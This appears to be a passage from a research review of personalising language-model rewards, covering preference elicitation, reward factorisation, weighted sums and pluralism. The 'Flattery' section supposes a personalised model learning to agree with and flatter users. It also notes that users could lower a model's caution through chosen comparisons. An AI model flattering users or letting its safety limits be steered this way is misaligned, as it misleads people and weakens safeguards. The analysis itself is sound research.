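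The method starts with a table showing which response each person preferred in each pair. Matrix factorisation splits this table into a set of scores for every response on several unnamed factors and a set of weights for every person. Further training then refines the weights and a small model that scores new responses. A person's reward is still a weighted sum, but the weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

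For a new user, the factors stay fixed and only the weights need estimating. After each answer, the program updates its estimate, finds the combination of factors whose weight is least certain, and generates two responses that differ along that combination. It measures certainty by adding up P(1 − P) times the squared differences for the past choices, as in the standard error above. It does not specifically look for pairs between which the person would be nearly indifferent, so its choice of questions might be improved. Even so, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

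An existing decoding method then uses the estimated reward to guide generation. In one test, a GPT-4 model produced several responses and the program kept the one with the highest personal reward. In another, a value model steered Qwen2.5 7B.

Because the factors are learned, they have no names. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label each factor from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which produced descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal". The labels make the weights easier to understand. However, the factorisation is not unique, since mixing the factors and adjusting everyone's weights to match gives exactly the same predictions. A user who corrects a single weight might therefore change a blend of several qualities.

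Most of the evidence comes from simulated people. In one dataset, language models played 84 users, each with two traits such as a liking for long answers. The other dataset was based on PRISM, a collection of judgements from about 1,500 real people around the world. PReF requires different people to judge the same responses, which PRISM's participants had not done, so the researchers had language models supply additional judgements on the participants' behalf.

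On the PRISM data, responses personalised by PReF beat ordinary ones 76.7 per cent of the time after five answers and 80.2 per cent after ten. Responses that followed instructions the participants had written won only 61.9 per cent of the time. Language models supplied choices for PReF to learn from and also judged the results, so these results mainly show that PReF predicts simulated people well, rather than that five answers reveal more than a person's own description.

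### A test with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 real people. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two responses to each and picked the better one. The program used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer's estimated preferences. The volunteers did not know that the two halves served different purposes.

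The volunteers preferred the adapted response 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6. This is encouraging, particularly because the factors came from the simulated users and GPT-4o had already been tuned to general preferences. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent comparisons would give, which suggests that some volunteers benefited much more than others.

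The result does not prove that the program had found each person's weights. Many of the volunteers may have shared a taste, perhaps for more detail, that GPT-4o's default responses did not satisfy. A program that learned this shared taste would win most comparisons without distinguishing between people. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by giving each volunteer a choice between a response adapted to them and one adapted to someone else.

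### A vector instead of weights

Some methods do not try to recover weights. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that summarises several of a person's choices as a vector (a short list of numbers). The reward model receives this vector together with the response to be scored. The encoder produces a probability distribution over vectors, so it can represent uncertainty when it has few choices to work from. Training rewards accurate predictions of each person's other choices and penalises distributions that are far from a standard one.

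Variational preference learning (VPL) can represent preferences that are not weighted sums. The only extra data it needs is several choices from each person.

To test VPL on language, Poddar and colleagues built artificial users from UltraFeedback. In the simplest version, half the users cared only about helpfulness and half only about honesty, and the researchers kept only the pairs of responses on which the two groups disagreed. With Llama 2 7B, an ordinary reward model predicted 47 per cent of choices correctly, about the same as guessing, while VPL predicted 76 per cent. With the smaller GPT-2, VPL scored 75 per cent for two types of user but only 61 per cent for four, where the ordinary model scored 53 per cent.

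These users are all extreme cases, which are the easiest to tell apart from a few choices. The tests do not show whether VPL could work out the weights of someone who cares about both qualities. VPL did worse with four types of user than with two, which suggests that finer distinctions would be harder.

Poddar and colleagues also found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different users, which makes it hard to train one model to serve everyone. They replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. This puts every user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, but discards some information about how strongly people care.

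Like PReF, VPL can choose its questions, selecting the set of pairs whose answers would reveal most about the vector. In simulated robot tasks, such as putting objects where a particular user wants them, choosing questions this way halved the number needed. Poddar and colleagues suggest that it could work for language models too, but their evidence comes only from the robot tasks.

A more serious problem is that the reward model can learn to ignore the vector and go back to giving everyone the same reward. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that this happened to VPL on UltraFeedback, where the users' vectors merged into a single cluster. On a much simpler dataset about pets, VPL worked with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but failed with an 8-billion-parameter one. Kim and Kim suggest that the larger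 text datasets are noisy and hard to compress, and that a powerful reward model can already predict many choices from the responses alone.

They test for this failure by reversing every choice a person made, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes, and comparing the two users' vectors. The average vector changes sign if the encoder works and stays the same if it has failed. Their method adds a training loss that pushes the two vectors in opposite directions, and it also changes how the reward model uses the vector. They report less collapse and better predictions.

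PReF estimates a new user's weights by logistic regression, so reversing every choice reverses the sign of the estimate. This is an advantage of keeping the weighted sum, if a weighted sum describes people well enough. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and with PAL, which represents each person as a point and scores responses by their distance from it. The table shows results for their 84 simulated users.

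| Method | After 5 answers | After 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these figures as measuring how well each method predicts choices, while the caption calls them win rates. Either way, VPL matches PReF at first but then stops improving, so it seems to make less use of additional answers. The simulated users each had two fixed traits, which may suit PReF's weighted sum better than real people's tastes would.

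### Weights predicted from the prompt

*Preference Orchestrator* avoids asking the user anything. It argues that people struggle to set weights for a particular prompt, such as a request for advice on a sensitive political topic. A small network reads the prompt and predicts the weights. To train it, the researchers take responses that people preferred in existing data, score them on every objective, and convert the scores to weights with

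weight on objective k = exp(r_k/τ) / (exp(r₁/τ) + exp(r₂/τ) + …)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. The idea is that a preferred response already has the right balance for its prompt.

This is a questionable way to infer what people value, because it doesn't take into account the response they rejected. Suppose the preferred response scores 1 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, and the rejected one scores 0 and 3. The two are equally harmless, so only helpfulness can explain the choice, but with τ = 1 the formula gives harmlessness a weight of 0.88. As in RMOD, adding a constant to one reward also changes the weights.

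The method still improved performance. With GPT-4o as the judge, a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on four objectives with predicted weights won 63.5 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 44.2 per cent with equal weights. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rates were 50.4 and 44.8 per cent. These results suggest that the best balance varies between prompts, but they measure general quality, not whether a particular user got the balance they wanted, and two people who type the same question receive the same weights.

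The paper also offers a theorem in favour of predicted weights, but as stated it proves less than the paper claims. The theorem gives a lower bound on how far each approach falls short of the best result. The bound for predicted weights shrinks towards zero as training data grow, which allows a small shortfall but doesn't guarantee one.

Son and colleagues mention another approach that uses only the prompt. It combines models so that the combination predicts the prompt's text as well as possible. This may identify the subject or style of a question, but someone's writing is only indirect evidence of how they would trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

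If the right balance depends on the question, a person's choices about recipes may be a poor guide to what they want from medical advice. A program could combine prompt-based and personal weights by starting with the weights predicted for a prompt and adjusting them for the individual, but it would then need each person's choices on several kinds of question.

### Changing preferences

A service could keep asking for occasional comparisons during ordinary conversations and update its estimate after each answer. This would spread out the effort, but people's preferences might change in the meantime.

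Suppose someone's weight on helpfulness falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.5 over 100 choices, with pairs that differ by 3 and −3. An estimate from all 100 choices would be about 0.6, which is 0.1 too high despite a standard error of less than 0.04. An estimate from the last 20 choices would be about 0.52, with a standard error of 0.07 or 0.08. The smaller sample is more accurate overall because the older choices reflect a preference the person no longer has.

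PReF's formula gives a person's first answer as much influence as the latest one. A developer could easily reduce the influence of older answers, but would have to choose how quickly it fades, and the right rate probably differs between people. The test with volunteers doesn't show what rate to use, because it used their first 15 choices to predict their next 15.

### Privacy

Poddar and colleagues point out that VPL needs only a few choices from a user, whereas some other methods need demographic or other personal information. This is an advantage when someone signs up, but the resulting vector is itself personal information and is meant to separate people by their preferences. If the training data include arguments about politics or religion, the vector could reveal views that a user never stated.

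Choosing questions well increases this risk, because a program that learns as much as possible from each answer can also profile someone efficiently. Unlike a user who types "80% harmless", a user who picks the better of two emails 15 times probably does not know what they have disclosed. Kirk and colleagues' concern about profiling without consent therefore applies even when the user answers every question willingly. A provider could reduce the problem by storing the estimate on the user's device, showing it in plain language and letting the user delete it.

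### Flattery

People may choose a response because it agrees with them or praises them. If the program doesn't measure flattery separately, it will attribute those choices to something else.

Suppose the more helpful response in every pair also contains a compliment, which the person with a true weight of 0.7 on helpfulness values at 0.4 points of weighted reward. The weighted difference rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The program then estimates a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and lowers the weight on harmlessness from 0.3 to 0.1, so the person gets a less cautious model because they enjoyed the compliments. More choices would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

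Because PReF learns its factors, one of them could turn out to measure agreement with the user, and the program would then agree more with anyone who liked that. This would not show up in win rates, because a flattering response counts as a success if people prefer it. Researchers could test for it by finding factual questions that volunteers get wrong, then checking whether personalised responses correct them less often than default responses do.

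Developers could also keep compliments and agreement with the user equal within each pair, so that choices depend less on a taste for flattery and more on the intended objectives. In any case, they should not let the estimated weights change the safety limit. Otherwise, someone could get harmful responses by consistently picking the less cautious answer in 15 harmless-looking comparisons.

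## Whether a few weights can represent what people value

Estimating a person's weights is worthwhile only if a weighted sum describes what that person wants. Critics doubt that it does, because people may follow rules that no weights can express, or hold values that have no common scale. But there are stronger arguments for linear scalarisation than its convenience.

### The convexity argument

Suppose one model averages 2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and another averages 1.5 on both. A service that picks one of them at random for each response, with equal odds, averages 1.75 on helpfulness and 0.75 on harmlessness. It can reach any point on the straight line between the two models' scores by changing the odds. The set of average scores the service can reach is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points.

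A convex set has no dents in its boundary, so through any point on the Pareto front there is a straight line that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives non-negative weights at which no other point has a higher weighted sum. The same holds with more than two objectives. Someone who cares only about average scores, and wants more of each, can therefore always find weights for which their favourite model is optimal, even if they would never describe their taste that way.

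However, the weights may not single out that model. In the toy case without a KL penalty, the full answer has the highest weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.75, the refusal when it is below 0.25, and the answer with cautions in between. Someone who wants as much help as possible with an average harmlessness of at least 0.75 should get the full answer half the time and the answer with cautions half the time. At a weight of exactly 0.75, this mix ties with every other mix of those two answers for the highest weighted sum. The KL penalty breaks such ties by leaving exactly one best model for each set of weights. The user may then need a different β as well as different weights.

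### How many factors predict people's choices

Convexity guarantees that suitable weights exist for objectives that someone has already listed. Whether a short list of objectives can represent what people value is an empirical question. Reward-factorisation studies offer some evidence by testing how well factors and weights learned from people's choices predict new choices.

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, gained little from more than six factors on PRISM, though this partly reflects how many weights can be estimated from the 40 answers they allowed per person. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) tried between 4 and 20 factors with VRF, a method that also estimates how uncertain each person's weights are (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*). Twelve factors worked best on PRISM, and eight worked best on both a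 set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users.

The PersonalLLM result is weak evidence about real people. PersonalLLM creates each simulated user by drawing random weights on ten existing reward models, so a weighted sum describes them by construction. VRF predicted 95.3 per cent of these users' choices when their tastes varied most, which shows that it can recover such weights when they exist.

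Real people are much harder to predict. *LoRe*, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), learns its factors as linear functions of an existing reward model's internal summary of each response. The table compares LoRe and VRF with a single reward model shared by everyone, on a scale where guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Test | Shared model | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, run by LoRe's designers | 62.5% | 71.0% | not tested |
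| PRISM, run by VRF's designers | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| Reddit summaries, run by LoRe's designers | 63.7% | 66.5% | not tested |
| Reddit summaries, run by VRF's designers | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |

On PRISM, personal weights improved accuracy by 8.5 points in one study and by less than 2 in the other. The studies used different base models and selected participants differently. Model size alone probably does not explain the gap, since VRF scored only 61.6 per cent even with an 8-billion-parameter model. Until someone reconciles these results, the evidence that a few factors capture individual differences in PRISM is weak.

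Between 29 and 40 per cent of PRISM choices remain unexplained, but not all of this is evidence against weighted sums. If people pick the response they like better only 70 per cent of the time, a program that knew their weights exactly would still be wrong on 30 per cent of their choices. The rest of the error could come from missing factors, poor scoring of responses, too few answers per person, or preferences that do not add up linearly. These causes cannot be told apart by measuring accuracy on new choices.

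Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, found many more useful factors. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted a model's internal summary of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences varied most, and made each direction a separate scorer. Performance improved up to about 100 scorers, although most of the best individual ones were among the first 40.

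With weights set from only five sample comparisons, 100 scorers built on a 2-billion-parameter reward model were 90.0 per cent accurate at judging qualities such as humour and scientific rigour, compared with 71.4 per cent for a single scorer trained on the same data. But 100 scorers using random directions reached 84.8 per cent, so most of the improvement came from having many scorers to reweight. The number of useful directions is therefore a poor estimate of how many things people value. The data also pooled judgements from people and GPT models, so they cannot be used to measure how individuals differ.

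### Differences that the responses never show

These studies can miss a factor that matters to people. In a weighted sum, each weight multiplies the difference between two responses on one factor. If the responses people compare never differ on religious outlook, for example, the weight on it has no effect on their choices and cannot be estimated from them.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about responses to everyday prompts. Most of the responses differed on one of two dimensions from international research on values: secular versus traditional values, or self-expression versus economic and physical security. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 language models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and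 covered only 41 per cent of people's scores on the two dimensions.

Preference datasets usually offer people up to four responses to each prompt. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional response and 30 per cent one that emphasised security. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised these shares to 60 and 53 per cent.

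They then tried to teach models each value using PRISM's prompts. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses beat the untuned ones only about as often as expected by chance, while models fine-tuned on the more varied responses won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The original responses were too similar for the models to learn the difference. A lack of disagreement among raters cannot explain the failure, because a GPT-4o judge chose the preferred responses in every version of the data.

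This weakens the case for six or twelve factors, because both numbers come from PRISM. The true number might still be small, but PRISM cannot establish that because it does not show two of the best-known differences in people's values.

### A rule that fits no weights

Some people follow rules that no fixed weights can reproduce. For example, someone might want a model to be as helpful as possible, provided its harmlessness score is not negative. If each response is scored as (helpfulness, harmlessness), this person picks (1, 0) over (5, −1) because the second response breaks the rule. They pick (2, 1) over (1, 3) because both are acceptable and the first is more helpful.

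With weight w on helpfulness, the first choice requires

w > 5w − (1 − w), so w < 0.2

and the second requires

2w + (1 − w) > w + 3(1 − w), so w > 2/3

No weight satisfies both conditions. A program that fitted a weight to equal numbers of these choices would produce one of about 0.19. That weight would give the person's actual choice a probability of 51 per cent in the first case and 19 per cent in the second.

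PReF also allows negative weights, and weights of −1 on both objectives fit the two choices perfectly. The fitted weights could therefore represent a careful person who wants help as someone who wants unhelpful and harmful responses.

The convexity argument still holds, but it applies to averages, which are not how this person judges a model. If the two choices come up equally often, the rule produces average scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Picking (5, −1) and (1, 3) instead would produce averages of 3 and 1, which are better on both objectives. The person rejects those picks because an especially harmless response to one question does not make up for a harmful response to another. Rules like this are common in ordinary life. For example, few people would accept one dangerous meal from a restaurant in return for several unusually safe ones.

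A defender of weighted sums can reply by adding a third objective that scores −1 when a response's harmlessness is negative and 0 otherwise. Weights of 0.15 on helpfulness, 0 on harmlessness and 0.85 on the new objective reproduce both choices, and they keep working as long as responses differ by no more than five points in helpfulness. The same method works for almost any rule, because a person's complete ranking of responses could be an objective. The claim that weighted sums represent people's values is therefore informative only if the objectives are few and someone fixes them before looking at the choices.

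The new objective also needs a threshold for what is acceptable, which comparisons do not supply. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so a reward model trained on comparisons can learn that one response is less harmful than another, but not whether either is acceptable. Rewards recovered from an expert have the same limitation. To set the threshold, a developer has to ask people directly which responses they consider acceptable.

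### Values without a common scale

A weighted sum gives every response a single total, so for any two responses, either one scores higher or they tie. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that people can still compare options whose values are incommensurable. She argues that two options can be on a par, meaning neither is better but they are not equally good.

The usual way to test whether two options are equally good is to improve one slightly. Someone with a serious illness may be unable to decide between a blunt account of their prospects and a gentler one. If the two were equally good, making the blunt account slightly clearer would make it the better choice, so if the person is still torn, the accounts were not equally good to begin with.

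One way to model this is to give the person a range of weights and call a response better only if it has the higher total at every weight in the range. Suppose the weight on helpfulness can be anything from 0.7 to 0.8. In the toy case, the full answer's total is then between 1.4 and 1.6, while the cautious answer's is always 1.5, so neither is better. If the full answer's helpfulness rises from 2 to 2.1, its total is between 1.47 and 1.68, and still neither is better. With a single weight, neither would be better only if the totals were equal, and the same increase would then make the full answer better.

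The difference is very hard to detect in ordinary preference data. If the improvement adds 0.1 to the weighted reward, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the share of people choosing the improved answer will rise from 50 to 52.5 per cent. Distinguishing that from no change takes about 1,600 choices. People also usually have to pick one response, so a choice between options on a par looks the same as a strong preference.

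Parity may do little harm when a model answers a single question, since either response would be reasonable. It matters more when a program estimates weights from arbitrary picks and applies those weights to other questions. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that people can resolve cases of parity by committing themselves to one option. If that is right, a user who moves a setting may be deciding what to care about rather than reporting a weight they already had. That would be a reason to offer users settings rather than infer them from past choices.

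In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object more broadly to treating preferences as the basis of alignment. They argue that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values, and that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable. They would instead align an assistant with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate. For example, a patient may prefer a doctor who always agrees with them, but the standards of medicine require honesty.

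Role standards would help with cases like flattery, where people's choices are a poor guide to what is good for them. They would not remove trade-offs, because a good doctor still has to balance frankness against kindness, and patients differ in the balance they want. A fixed rule could exclude dishonest responses, and weights could then let the patient choose among the honest ones.

### Context

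People also seem to want different things in different situations, such as frank answers about cooking and cautious ones about medicine. This alone does not show that fixed weights are inadequate. A frank answer about cooking probably scores about as well on harmlessness as a cautious one, so helpfulness decides between them. In medicine, the harmlessness scores differ more, so the cautious answer can get the higher total score with the same weights.

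Fixed weights fail only when someone would trade the same scores at different rates in different situations. A novelist might put a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness when asking about a crime scene and 0.3 when asking about their own medication. With the toy case's scores, they would want the full answer for the novel and the cautious answer about the medication. A fixed weight of 0.6, the average of the two, gives the cautious answer both times.

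Lee, Kweon and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the choices of PRISM participants by style, and one person's ten choices fell into five styles. VRF treats this spread as uncertainty about what the person wants, but the person might have clear preferences that differ between questions. Lee, Kweon and colleagues leave adapting to each question for future work.

Letting the weights depend on the prompt would accommodate such a person, but it would lose some of the simplicity that made a few weights attractive.

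### What developers measure and what they call harmless

Weights can only balance the objectives that developers offer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both replies are equally helpful, harmless and humorous, any weighting of those objectives gives them the same score.

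Learning the factors from people's choices between responses avoids relying on the developer's list, provided the responses differ in the ways people care about. Users could also describe their own objectives in words. Methods that derive rewards from prompts already allow this without a new reward model, but the model may interpret a phrase differently from the user, especially with words such as "respectful" and "fair", whose meaning people dispute.

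People also disagree about what counts as "harmless". A question about a religious custom might get two equally helpful responses, one that criticises the custom and one that declines to judge it. Suppose the developer's reward model scores the criticism 0 for harmlessness and the neutral response 1. One user might agree because the criticism could encourage hostility towards believers, while another might think the neutral response is more harmful because it protects a custom that hurts people.

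The second user cares about harmlessness as much as the first, but no ordinary setting gives them the response they want. The neutral response scores higher than the criticism at every positive weight on harmlessness and ties with it at zero. Only a negative weight would select the criticism, and it would also favour harmful responses to other questions, such as one about poisons. Changing the weight cannot fix this because the problem is in the score itself.

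Pooling raters' judgements hides their disagreements. If raters split evenly over which of two responses is less harmful, a shared reward model will learn roughly equal scores for both, just as it would if no rater had a preference.

A developer could train a separate harmlessness model for each group of people. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the MaxMin method trains a language model to do as well as possible for the worst-served subgroup. This protects minorities better than averaging across groups does, but someone has to define the groups. Bose and colleagues warn that fixed categories can overlook differences within each group. Two members of the same religion may well disagree about whether criticising one of its customs is harmful.

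By the convexity argument, the MaxMin solution also maximises some weighted sum of the groups' average scores. The program finds those weights instead of a user choosing them. So although group reward models allow people to disagree about what harmlessness means, they still require trading one group's score against another's.

### Showing a range of views and matching a population

Supporters of user control favour steerable pluralism, under which each response should reflect one chosen position. A single set of weights is badly suited to Overton and distributional pluralism, the other two ideals that Sorensen and colleagues describe.

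Overton pluralism requires a model to present every reasonable answer. Weighting helpfulness will not make a model do this unless the helpfulness score rewards covering several views. Otherwise, the developer would need a separate score for coverage and a way to decide which views are reasonable, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult.

Modular Pluralism collects views from models tuned for particular communities and uses another model to summarise those views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. Extra models do not guarantee better coverage, since prompting a single model consistently covered more of the relevant values than Modular Pluralism did on *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions.

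Researchers usually use opinion surveys to test for distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match a population's. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as two widely used benchmarks.

A single weight cannot match a divided population. Suppose 60 per cent of people would give the full answer in the toy case, 40 per cent would refuse, and nobody would give the answer with cautions. The closed form for a tuned model implies that

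(probability of cautious answer)² = 0.9 · exp(1/β) · (probability of full answer) · (probability of refusal)

The weights do not appear in this formula. At any weights and any β, a model that often gives the full answer and often gives the refusal must also often give the cautious answer, because the cautious answer's combined reward is always above the average of the other two.

Drawing the weights at random for each response solves the problem. With β = 0.1, a service could put all the weight on helpfulness for 60 per cent of responses and all of it on harmlessness for the rest. It would then give the full answer 59.8 per cent of the time, refuse 39.6 per cent of the time, and almost never give the cautious answer. Weights can therefore represent a divided population if the developer keeps the whole distribution of weights instead of averaging it.

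Matching the spread of views in a population is useful for simulating a survey but questionable for an assistant. If a tenth of people believe something false about a medicine, few users would want a one-in-ten chance of hearing it. Giving several reasonable views can also be unhelpful when someone needs a quick decision. Neither ideal replaces a user's own settings, but a request for balance can mean either of them instead of equal weights.

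### Data that would decide between the views

A good test would first measure how consistent people are by asking each participant to repeat some comparisons several weeks later. If people made the same choice 75 per cent of the time, and a few weights predicted their choices in new comparisons with about the same accuracy, a more complex theory could explain little more. If the weights were much less accurate, it would be more likely that people's choices depend on missing factors or non-linear rules.

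The comparisons should include sets in which a participant's choices could be inconsistent with any non-negative weights, as were the two choices made by the person with a harmlessness threshold. Each participant would have to score the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the developer's scores might not match their own. Participants should also be able to say that neither response is better or that neither is acceptable. Repeating a difficult comparison with one response improved by several different amounts would test for parity. Including a range of topics would show whether weights estimated from choices about recipes also predict choices about medicine.

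Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their survey, supplies some of what such a study needs. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, who chose between deliberately varied responses. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers could factorise real disagreements without using language models to fill the gaps, as PReF had to do with PRISM. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and participants explained 44 per cent of their choices in words. Researchers might find rules in those explanations, such as rejecting any response that gives dangerous advice, that a fitted weight would not show.

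Researchers could then use the same held-out choices to compare a shared reward model, a few personal weights, many personal weights, weights that vary by topic, and a threshold rule. They should test the threshold rule mainly on pairs where one response is unacceptable. Such pairs may be rare in everyday conversation, so a weighted sum could have high average accuracy and still fail on the choices people care about most.
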